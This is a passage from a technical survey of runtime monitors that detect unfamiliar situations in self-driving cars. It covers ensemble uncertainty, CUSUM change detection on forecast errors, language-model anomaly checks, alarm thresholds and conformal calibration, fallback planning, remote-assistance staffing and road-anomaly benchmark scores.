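Filos and colleagues then tested whether the score gives warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds before the crash, a window based on studies of drivers' reaction times. They judged the ensemble's variance to be a useful warning, but not the single model's likelihood. Their evidence is a plot without miss or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how many alarms the same threshold would raise on an uneventful drive.

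Searching for a plan also takes computing time. Choosing from a library of 64 typical expert trajectories was 20 times faster than optimizing a new one. The chosen plans were no worse in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. A library of manoeuvres from one town may not contain the curve that a roundabout requires.

Ensemble disagreement has since become a common score, and the variant AdaRIP uses it to decide when to learn during a drive. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a paper on learned models of how a system moves, lists ensemble disagreement and nearest-neighbour distance as standard choices. It also warns against relying on a threshold calibrated to pass a chosen share of recorded data, because that guarantee doesn't automatically carry over once a different driving policy leads the vehicle into different states.

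Speed is another objection to ensembles. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025), an ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds, compared with 5.1 for a monitor that runs a single predictor. The ensemble's time seems tolerable for a planner that updates ten times a second, though it leaves less time for everything else. The more serious concern, which Guo and Su raise in their 2026 paper, is that an ensemble may remain overconfident under a severe shift. They did not include ensembles in their accuracy tests, so they did not measure this effect. Li and colleagues object to ensembles of classifiers on similar grounds.

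### Accumulating prediction errors

A driving system can check its forecasts against what happens next. If it predicts that a van will be 12 metres ahead in half a second, its sensors will show half a second later whether it is. People often brake and swerve, so one bad forecast is only weak evidence that a situation is unfamiliar. A run of forecasts that are all somewhat worse than usual is stronger evidence, and sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect such a run quickly.

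Its standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts in its survey of the field. Let f be the distribution of prediction errors in familiar driving and g their distribution after the situation has changed. With each new error ε_t, the monitor updates a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)]), starting from S₀ = 0,

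and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The log-likelihood ratio is positive if the error is more typical of the changed situation and negative if it is more typical of familiar driving. The maximum with zero matters because without it, an hour of good forecasts would push the total far below zero, and a real change would take a long time to bring it back up.

Suppose that errors in familiar driving follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean then moves to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for an error ε is then ε − ½. For the errors 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, the total is 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and then 2.3.

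After the change, each error adds ½ on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between g and f, which measures how much evidence one reading supplies. The total therefore takes about h/D = 2h readings to reach the threshold. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a bound for false alarms, which on average come at least e^h readings apart. At 10 readings per second:

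- With h = 12, the delay is about 24 readings, or 2.4 seconds. False alarms come on average at least 163,000 readings apart, which is about 4.5 hours.
- With h = 5, the delay is about 10 readings, or 1 second. The guaranteed interval is only 148 readings, or about 15 seconds.

At 44 mph, the car travels about 47 metres during the longer delay and 20 metres during the shorter one.

The actual interval between false alarms is longer than the guaranteed one. *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, tabulates average run lengths for a CUSUM that subtracts a fixed reference value from each reading. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best reference value is half the shift one wants to detect, which here gives the same ε − ½. With h = 5, the table gives an average of 931 readings (93 seconds) between false alarms and a detection delay of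 10.4 readings (1.04 seconds). That interval is about six times the guaranteed one, and the ratio is about the same for h = 6. If it holds at h = 12, one car would average a little more than a day between false alarms, which would still mean many alarms across a fleet.

No detector can avoid this trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to errors in language models, explains that to keep false alarms γ readings apart, a detector must accumulate about ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm. Each reading supplies D units, so the delay cannot be much shorter than ln γ / D when γ is large. CUSUM comes close to that limit. The trade-off is favourable, though. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that, in simulations of a related test with the same shift, about 14 more readings of delay cut the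 probability of a false alarm a thousandfold.

Small shifts take far longer to detect than large ones. In the SAS table, with h = 5 and the same reference value, a shift of two standard deviations takes 4 readings to detect, half a standard deviation takes 38, and a quarter of one takes 142.

The assumptions behind these numbers don't hold in real traffic. Ten forecasts made within one second about the same van will mostly share the same error, so they provide less evidence than ten independent readings, and false alarms are likely to be more frequent than calculated. Engineers also have to guess g, because they don't know how large the errors will be in a situation nobody has anticipated. A three-second forecast can be scored in full only after three seconds. A monitor can instead score just the first half-second, but it would then miss any errors that appear later.

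Such a monitor might have helped in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software mispredicted the woman's path for most of the approach. An alarm delayed by about a second could still have come while the car had time to brake. But the monitor would have needed its own record of her movements, since Uber's software kept discarding its record.

### Prediction errors in ordinary traffic

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee et al., 2024) applies CUSUM to the errors in a car's forecasts of other road users, and assumes one error distribution for all familiar driving. That assumption is too simple, because errors are normally higher in a crowded city centre than on the road to the airport. A threshold that suits one of these settings will detect unfamiliar situations too slowly or raise too many false alarms in the other.

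Guo and Su examined this in 2025 with two trajectory predictors and three public datasets, from American highways, from Boston and Singapore, and from dense traffic in Beijing. In every combination, the errors fell into two overlapping groups, a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode made up 5.9% of the readings for one predictor on the highways and 42.3% for the other in Beijing. In the scenes they plotted, the number of road users and their speeds barely changed when the mode did, so a monitor has to infer the mode from the errors themselves. Their method does so at every time step:

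1. Compare the latest error with the two distributions, weighted by how common each mode is, and choose the more probable mode.
2. Update that mode's threshold according to how much its last 50 errors varied, and smooth the result.
3. Add the log-likelihood ratio to a running total kept for that mode, using that mode's own f.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches the threshold, then reset both totals to zero.

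The threshold before smoothing is (2/d²) × ln((1 − β)/α), where α and β are target rates for false alarms and misses, and d is a set fraction of the standard deviation in that mode. The logarithm comes from a classical test by Abraham Wald, which uses it alone as the limit on accumulated evidence. Dividing it by d²/2 gives something closer to a number of readings, so it seems safer to treat α and β as tuning settings than as rates the method will achieve.

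Guo and Su altered recorded trajectories from a chosen moment onwards so that they knew exactly when each change began. They searched for small, physically possible changes that would cause large prediction errors. The two-mode monitor reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.95 for the two predictors, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for the single-distribution version. In simulations, the two-mode monitor cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 time steps when modes persisted for a while and then switched, but barely shortened it when the mode never changed.

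The headline figures assume that the monitor is given g, the error distribution after the change. Without g, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895 and the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. The false-alarm rate in that comparison was about 0.035 per step. By the paper's definition, that is one false alarm about every 29 steps, or every three seconds if the monitor ran at 10 Hz. Average precision was about 0.11 and 0.20, at least twice the older version's values, but most alarms were still wrong when averaged over thresholds.

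Their 2026 method doesn't need g. It examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can detect changes in how errors follow one another as well as in their size. For each block of 50 errors, it measures how far the pairs differ from those in familiar driving, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total. The distance measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar pairs are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Guo and Su show that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. This guarantee applies if the real shift is larger than the allowance, which nobody can check before encountering the shift.

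| Data | AUROC, 2025 method | AUROC, 2026 method | FPR95, 2025 method | FPR95, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American highways | 0.88 | 0.93 | 36% | 24% |
| Boston and Singapore | 0.82 | 0.89 | 43% | 31% |
| Beijing | 0.77 | 0.84 | 51% | 39% |

The newer method is better everywhere, but both are weakest in dense city traffic, where a car probably needs them most. A car could not slow down for 39% of familiar readings, so its developers would have to accept more misses. When the changed distribution was unknown, a simpler CUSUM that assumes a minimum shift in the errors was just as fast, with a delay of 16.4 steps compared with 16.7. Guo and Su point out that this is true only if the assumed shift is right.

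Collecting a block of 50 errors takes five seconds at 10 Hz, but the reported delays are shorter than that. They presumably come from a version that updates a sliding window at each step, which the paper mentions in its timing comparison.

The unfamiliar data in these tests are artificial too. To imitate the effects of snow, failing sensors or an emergency vehicle cutting in, Guo and Su moved the recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the mean prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. This is a reasonable way to get exact change times, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the monitor would respond to a pickup being towed backwards.

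### Language models that judge the whole scene

Monitoring prediction errors won't detect an unfamiliar scene if every road user moves as expected. For example, a truck carrying traffic lights drives like any other truck, but a self-driving car might brake for the lights. To avoid that mistake, the software has to recognize that the truck is carrying them.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divide this job between a fast check and a slow one. The fast check is a nearest-neighbour detector that works on descriptions in words:

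1. Before deployment, turn recordings of uneventful operation into short descriptions of the objects in view and their surroundings.
2. Use a language model to convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and store it.
3. During operation, do the same for the current scene and measure how similar its embedding is to the closest stored ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the scene is less similar than, say, 95% of the stored scenes are to one another.

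A description such as "traffic light on a truck" can be far from every stored description even if both objects are common. The alarm starts the slow check, in which a larger language model reasons about whether the oddity is dangerous, then chooses either to continue or to carry out one of several prepared fallbacks. In a test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than guessing, with rates of 52% and 46%, respectively.

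Describing the scene and computing a small embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a computer made for robots. Generating written reasoning took 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, both queried over a network. A car at 44 mph would travel about 60 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 370 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Newer models may be faster, but a planner still has to allow for the delay.

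Sinha and colleagues therefore have the planner compute a path to every fallback in advance. After an alarm, the vehicle follows a course that keeps every fallback within reach for as long as the language model could take to answer, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated quadrotor scenarios, the drone reached the chosen landing area every time, compared with 23% of the time with a planner that ignored the delay and 15% with one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, less than either model needed in the hardware timings. Their proof covers whether the vehicle can reach the fallback the language model chooses, but the model may choose the wrong one.

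For cars, they tested only anomaly detection, using 840 written scenarios and CARLA images, without any driving. The CARLA scenes imitated known failures such as the stop sign on a billboard. Embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, detected 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of the car's object detector, detected 40% with a 13% false-alarm rate.

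This comparison favors the language model, because Sinha and colleagues gave it correct lists of the objects in each scene. Their real object detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs as images of stop signs, which would make a normal street seem odd. CLIP image embeddings, which don't require descriptions, caught 86% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. But the stored examples included normal images from the same routes. When the researchers removed every route that passed an anomaly from those examples, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because normal streets with no stored examples also looked unfamiliar.

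In later work, researchers ask the model more specific questions. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) focuses on the relation between two objects, and Adejumo and colleagues (2026) focus on the car's response. The response is closer to what a planner needs to check, since a truck full of traffic lights requires no action as long as the car keeps driving.

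## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the car's response

A detector that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms on the road, because unfamiliar scenes are rare there. Suppose a car encounters 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms would be correct.

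For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or 95 familiar scenes wrongly flagged. Current detectors have much higher rates. Even on highways, the 2026 monitor by Guo and Su had an FPR95 of 24%.

A 5% false-alarm rate also means 1,800 false alarms an hour if the detector scores every frame at 10 frames per second. They would come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike, but few passengers would tolerate a car that braked even once per burst.

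An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time, or about once in 53 alarms, can still be worth acting on. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but not if it makes an emergency stop. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold and the response together.

### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability, given the detector's score, that the model will mishandle the scene. Let B be the harm that a response would prevent in that case, and C the harm that the response would cause otherwise. The response is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

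p > C / (B + C).

For example, suppose B is 1,000 units, a needless slowdown does 5 units of harm, and a needless stop in traffic does 100. The car should then slow down if p is above 0.5%, but stop only if p is above 9%. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time justifies slowing down but not stopping.

Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, but rough ratios are often enough to rule out a response. A reasonable procedure is:

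1. List the responses the car can carry out and the time each one needs.
2. For each response, estimate the harm of a miss and the harm of responding needlessly.
3. Decide what miss rate is tolerable, and set the threshold to achieve it on held-out data, meaning recordings that nobody used to train the model or the detector.
4. Run the detector on many hours of ordinary driving and count the alarms.

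If step 4 gives too many alarms, the engineers cannot raise the threshold without breaking the limit set in step 3. They then need a better detector, a milder response or a narrower operational design domain.

Dario and colleagues offer useful measures for the last two steps. Besides residual hazard and availability cost, they report safety gain, the share of dangerous images that a monitor correctly rejects. They count an image as dangerous if the runway finder makes any error on it, so the measures reflect failure rather than novelty. The measures don't reflect how much harm each error would do, so the engineers have to weigh that themselves.

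Engineers should count alarms across the whole set of detectors, because each detector can add false alarms. One of Dario and colleagues' monitors checks an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme. If each check flags 1% of familiar images, the monitor could flag up to 4% of them.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way to carry out step 3 with a mathematical limit on the miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. In a simplified form, for a detector with an unfamiliarity score, it works like this:

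1. Collect M recorded cases in which the car needed an alarm.
2. Compute the detector's score for each case and sort the scores.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm for any score at or above it.

If a new dangerous case comes from the same source as the M recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if its score ranks among the lowest k, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(M + 1). With 39 cases and k = 2, that is 2/40, or 5%. To guarantee 5% with 19 cases, the threshold has to be the lowest recorded score, and with fewer cases, the detector has to raise an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues suggest using about 30 cases.

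The limit on the miss rate holds however bad the score is, but a bad score can cause many false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers in a robot-arm test, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised an alarm in 90 to 95% of harmless cases. With a real trajectory predictor and 50 to 70 dangerous examples from drives in Boston and Singapore, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The limit also doesn't depend on how rare danger is, because the calculation uses only dangerous cases.

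But the 5% is an average over all the sets of cases the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than that. To show with 95% confidence that one fixed threshold misses no more than 5%, they would need to test it on 59 independent dangerous cases without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues say this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. They found no strong clustering across 100 random splits of a driving dataset, but with the method set to 6%, the miss rate had a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points (variance 0.0014). Small samples could explain much of that spread, but some splits must have had miss rates well above 6%.

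The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the recorded ones. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, include the effect in their limit:

probability of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the risk the engineers choose, and TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of failures used for calibration and the distribution of those met in operation. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the first two terms add up to 5% and TV is 0.3, the limit is 35%. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions.

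One test of the method used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and an alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs that included night, rain and snow, then tested on 900 more with the same mix of conditions. The miss rate stayed within the limit set for it, and there were almost no false alarms even at a limit of 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, although it would have done so in over 80% of the runs that the alarm cut short.

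Conformal calibration works well for changes that engineers can anticipate and sample, such as a fleet's first winter. It gives no assurance about a kangaroo if the calibration data contains nothing similar. The calibration drives should use the same control software as the final system, because a car that slows down earlier encounters different situations.

### Responses in order of severity

The table lists the main responses from least to most disruptive. The distances are for a car travelling at 44 mph on a dry road.

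| Response | Time it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious plan | One planning cycle, about 0.1 seconds | All the candidate plans may share the same mistake, and hesitation can confuse other drivers |
| Lower speed | About 5 seconds and 75 metres to halve the speed by braking gently | A driver behind may hit the car or overtake dangerously |
| Second sensor or model | About 0.1 seconds for another lidar scan, but seconds for a large language model | It may have the same blind spot and cancel a correct alarm |
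| Remote assistant | Seconds to minutes, plus any queue | The advice may be wrong or out of date, and the car may block the road while it waits |
| Stop | About 3 seconds and 29 metres if braking hard, or 7 seconds and 67 metres if braking moderately | Another vehicle may hit the car from behind, or the car may end up in a live lane or in an ambulance's way |

The best response depends partly on the cause of the alarm. Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred road sign may need different handling from a sign the model has never seen. Another camera might read the blurred sign, but it would not help with the new one.

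The choice of response also depends on how much time is left. A car three seconds from an obstacle can't wait for a remote assistant. Slowing down first makes the slower responses more practical, because the car covers less ground while it waits.

### Keeping a fallback available

A fallback is what the car does once its software no longer classifies normal driving as safe. It should end in a mitigated risk condition, a stable state with a lower risk of harm, which many older documents call a "minimal risk condition". A car parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway fits that description much better than one stopped in the middle lane. But to reach the shoulder, the car has to find a gap in the traffic, possibly using the perception software that has just failed.

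Sinha and colleagues therefore plan the fallback before anything goes wrong. The engineers first define a recovery set, which contains states where the vehicle can stay safe using only the sensors they still trust. The vehicle then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a normal plan and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set, with the same first action in both.
2. Carry out that shared action and compute both plans again.
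3. If the alarm goes off, follow the most recent fallback plan computed before it.

Because the first action is the same, the vehicle never takes an action that would make the fallback impossible. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. It slowed before the strip and crossed only after finding a path to a landing area on the far side. Similarly, a car should not drive onto a level crossing until there is room for it on the other side.

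The safety proof assumes that the vehicle stays safe once it reaches the recovery set. That is reasonable for a simulated aircraft stopped on an empty runway, but the safety of a car stopped in traffic also depends on the drivers behind it.

### Grading and holding alarms

Since each response has its own drawbacks, each can have its own threshold. For example, a car might slow down at a score of 0.6, request remote help at 0.8, and stop at 0.95 if a second sensor gives a consistent reading.

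Scores fluctuate from frame to frame. If four consecutive frames score 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.63, a single threshold of 0.6 would switch the response on, off and on again in less than half a second. To prevent this, the software can keep the alarm on until the score has stayed below a lower threshold, such as 0.5, for three seconds. Sinha and colleagues' system never cancels an alarm, and they leave a return to normal operation to future work. A robotaxi with such a system would need someone to reset it after every false alarm.

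Keeping each alarm on for a minimum time prolongs false alarms. If 5% of familiar frames triggered an alarm independently and each alarm lasted at least three seconds, the car would be in an alarm state about 79% of the time. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce this. With independent errors, there would be about 4.5 false alarms an hour, and each alarm would be delayed by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 44 mph travels about 4 metres. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Sequential change detection, such as CUSUM, is a more systematic way to combine evidence over time.

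### When many cars ask for help at once

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when their software is uncertain what to do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote agents answer specific requests from the cars but don't drive them, and the cars can reject the agents' advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

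To estimate how many agents a fleet needs, Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, which comes from the staffing of call centres. If N agents are on duty and the requests would keep A of them busy on average, the probability that a request has to wait is

P = X / (X + Σ Aⁱ/i!), with X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to N − 1.

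Suppose 70 agents serve 3,000 cars and each request takes five minutes. If each car asks for help once every five hours, 50 agents are busy on average, and only about 0.5% of requests have to wait. If requests increase by 30%, about 44% have to wait. If they increase by 40%, the queue keeps growing. We can't tell how close any real fleet is to that point. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

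The formula also assumes that cars send requests independently. This often fails, because a snowstorm or a blackout can present every car in a city with an unfamiliar scene at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

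Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. He also considers Boston, where about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment. If they all asked for help at once, the last cars would wait about 35 minutes, even with every operator in the country on duty.

Much smaller groups can also overload a centre. If an average of 50 agents were busy and requests arrived in batches of ten that all took equally long, demand would exceed 70 agents about 13% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the cars asked independently. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study such batches in a system that asks for help in advance. As a car approaches a difficult spot, the system simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each one to a different person,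 so that the car has an answer ready for whichever occurs. This saves time on the road, but a single car occupies many people at once.

One agent might handle several cars. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, suggests that this is feasible within limits, though its data come from "alert and refreshed" operators. Stopped cars can also block one another, as some did during the San Francisco power cut. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that agents may then have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

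A car therefore needs a fallback for when a remote agent doesn't answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach an agent in time. The report notes that this assumes the car can pull over safely without help. The agent's answer can also be wrong. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

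### Protection when no alarm comes

All these responses start with an alarm, so if the detector misses an unfamiliar scene, the car carries on as normal with a wrong output, however good the fallback is. Sinha and colleagues' safety proof likewise requires the alarm to go off no later than the first serious perception error. The car therefore also needs checks that don't use the unfamiliarity score.

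A collision check compares the planned path with lidar and radar measurements and brakes if something solid is in the way, however the camera network classifies it. The check should not rely on the camera network's list of objects, because it would then miss any object the network missed. It must also brake without a built-in delay of the kind Uber's system had. It may still miss a flat fire hose or a flooded road.

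Other checks apply rules to the planned path. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor that uses reachable sets, which contain every position another road user could reach within a given time. For example, a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. The car can avoid that area without predicting where the person will go, and a change of label from "bicycle" to "other" doesn't have to affect the calculation. But in dense traffic these areas would soon cover most of the road, so the designers have to assume that other road users will follow some rules.

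A monitor of the operational design domain can also still act, and if it uses separate sensors, such as satellite positioning, it keeps working when the camera image is poor. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify its explicit rules much more easily than a learned detector.

Maps provide another check. Goodall describes a "digital fence", a barrier that a map provider adds to the map and that the car will not cross, whatever its sensors detect. He discusses it as a way for governments to enforce a lockdown, but the same mechanism could keep a car off a roundabout's central island or out of a flooded underpass. A fence added by mistake could keep a whole fleet off an open road. Fences also work only for hazards that someone has mapped, so they would not stop a car from driving over a fire hose laid a minute earlier.

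## Testing a detector before it is relied on

To choose a threshold and a response, developers need to know how often a detector misses unfamiliar scenes and how often it raises false alarms. Most published figures come from three public collections of street images: LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. The best detectors now get almost perfect scores on parts of these collections, but several do very badly on other images.

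### The main road-anomaly benchmarks

All three benchmarks are meant for networks trained on Cityscapes. People have outlined the unfamiliar objects in each image, and a detector does well if it gives the pixels inside the outlines higher scores than the rest.

| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar objects | Area scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043, from 12 scenes in Germany in clear weather | 1,709 small obstacles of 7 types | Road |
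| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000, based on Cityscapes | Pasted animals and household items | Road and surroundings |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 275, from LostAndFound | Small real obstacles | Road and surroundings |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | 100, from around the world | 262 objects of 26 types, such as animals and unusual vehicles | Road and surroundings |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 327, from Switzerland and Germany, some at night or in snow | 388 obstacles of 31 types, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps | Road |

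The original LostAndFound labels, from 2016, counted children and bicycles as unfamiliar, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan, Lis and colleagues removed the images labelled this way and some labelling errors to make the NoKnown version, described in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021). They also collected the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets and kept the labels secret, so researchers have to submit their predictions to a server. This makes it harder to tune a detector to the test labels.

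The labelling rules make the task easier than it is in driving. In the anomaly images, Chan and colleagues excluded mountains, water and street lights from scoring. A later detector, LARAD, wrongly flagged distant mountains in one of its developers' examples, but that error would not lower its score on these images. In the obstacle images, only the road is scored. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a car usually needs another network to find the road first. Chan and colleagues also excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, from their experiments because they differed so much from the training data.

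Average precision and FPR95 count pixels, so large objects dominate them. If a test contained one obstacle of 9,500 pixels and ten of 50 pixels each, a detector could catch 95% of the pixels and still miss ten of the eleven obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also has an object-level score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of obstacles found, FP the number of false ones and FN the number missed. A detector that finds 8 of 10 obstacles and reports 4 false ones gets 16/22, or about 0.73. The benchmark averages F1 over several rules for how closely the detected region has to match the object.

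### Current scores

In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) reached an average precision of 95.5% on the obstacle images, the highest so far. Their detector estimates the density of features from large pretrained networks, then uses a version of the Segment Anything Model to average the resulting scores over whole objects. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) reached 96.59% on the anomaly images. They trained their detector partly on street scenes in which they had moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road.

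The table gives FPR95 in per cent for these two detectors and four older ones. RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, S2M passes suspicious boxes to the Segment Anything Model, and PixOOD compares pretrained features without outlier training. The figures come from Delić et al., Mu et al., Shoeb et al. and Zhao et al. The times were measured on different graphics cards.

| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Time per image |
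|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2M | 0.02 | 1.04 | – | 0.28 s |
| SAFe | 0.04 | 4.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 s |
| LARAD | 0.07 | 2.51 | 11.58 | 0.07 s |
| RbA | 0.08 | 4.6 | 6.30 | 0.18 s |
| UNO | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.70 | – |
| PixOOD | 0.30 | 54.3 | 0.54 | – |

Among the five detectors with scores on both sets of small obstacles, the ranking on Fishyscapes LostAndFound is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Some of this reversal may come from differences between papers. For example, Mu and colleagues list 0.54% for a recently published version of PixOOD, while Delić and colleagues measured 8.9% on the public validation images. SAFe's 11.0% also comes from validation images. Even so, it's hard to call any of these detectors the best.

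Processing speed also affects how the detectors compare. At 44 mph, a car would travel about 150 metres while SAFe processed one image, but less than 2 metres while LARAD did.

### What an FPR95 figure means for a car

An obstacle image has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and about 39% of them, or 810,000, show clear road. SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% therefore means about 324 wrongly flagged pixels per image. The average obstacle covers about 2,100 pixels. If the false pixels form patches of that size, about one image in six contains a false obstacle, or roughly 1.5 every second for a camera taking 10 images a second. If they are scattered specks, the software could discard them all and raise no false alarms. A car using a detector with this FPR95 could therefore drive normally or brake repeatedly for nothing, depending on how the false pixels are grouped.

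On LostAndFound-NoKnown, RbA has an FPR95 of 22.57%. A threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels therefore also flags more than a fifth of the clear road as obstacles, which is too many false alarms for a car to drive with.

A detector can score well on pixels but much worse on individual objects. *OoDIS* (2024) adds labels for individual objects to existing benchmark images, because a planner or tracker needs separate objects. On the obstacle images, SAFe's average precision is 95.5% for pixels but 41.7% when it has to find and outline each object. The next-best detector in the comparison scores 27.2% for objects.

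Lidar scores are much lower. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with eight cameras and tested the result on 1,960 scans containing real unexpected objects. The detector had an AUROC of 97.24% and an FPR95 of 10.61%. At the FPR95 threshold, it wrongly flagged 20.55 million points, or about 10,500 per scan, and correctly flagged about 42 per scan, so only about one flagged point in 250 belonged to an unfamiliar object.

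### What the 2025 review found

Shoeb and colleagues compared 25 entries on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles and 16 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Five of the seven best methods on the obstacle images used Mask2Former. Simple confidence scores ranked near the bottom. Softmax had an FPR95 of 16.6% on the obstacles and 33.2% on LostAndFound, and an ensemble did even worse, at 77.2% and 82.0%. Ensembles were useful for judging planned paths in the CARNOVEL tests, so a method's success at one driving task is poor evidence that it will succeed at another.

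Training with artificial outliers cut RbA's FPR95 on the obstacles from 3.33% to 0.08%. In the reviewers' own experiment with one pretrained network, it cut the FPR95 of a score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities from 4.27% to 0.99% on the obstacles and from 14.86% to 1.15% on LostAndFound.

In the review, metrics also disagreed sharply about a detector built on features from the Segment Anything Model. It had the best F1 on both sets, but its FPR95 on LostAndFound was 100%. Apparently more than 5% of the obstacle pixels had the lowest possible score, perhaps because no prompt had led the model to outline them, so catching 95% meant flagging the whole road. The detector's outlines of the obstacles it did find were good.

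### Weather, damaged cameras and deliberate attacks

Road-anomaly benchmarks mostly test detectors on new objects, but some other tests alter the whole image. In April 2026, researchers presented a comparison of nine detectors from four families, which were distance-based, density-based, reconstruction-based and based on generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that train against each other to produce realistic images). They altered simulated and real driving images with three kinds of artificial weather and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to make a network fail. They measured AUROC, average precision, F1 at five thresholds and running time.

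Distance-based detectors had the best overall scores and were the most consistent across datasets and alterations, followed closely by density-based ones. The other two families varied more and became less reliable under attacks and complex alterations.

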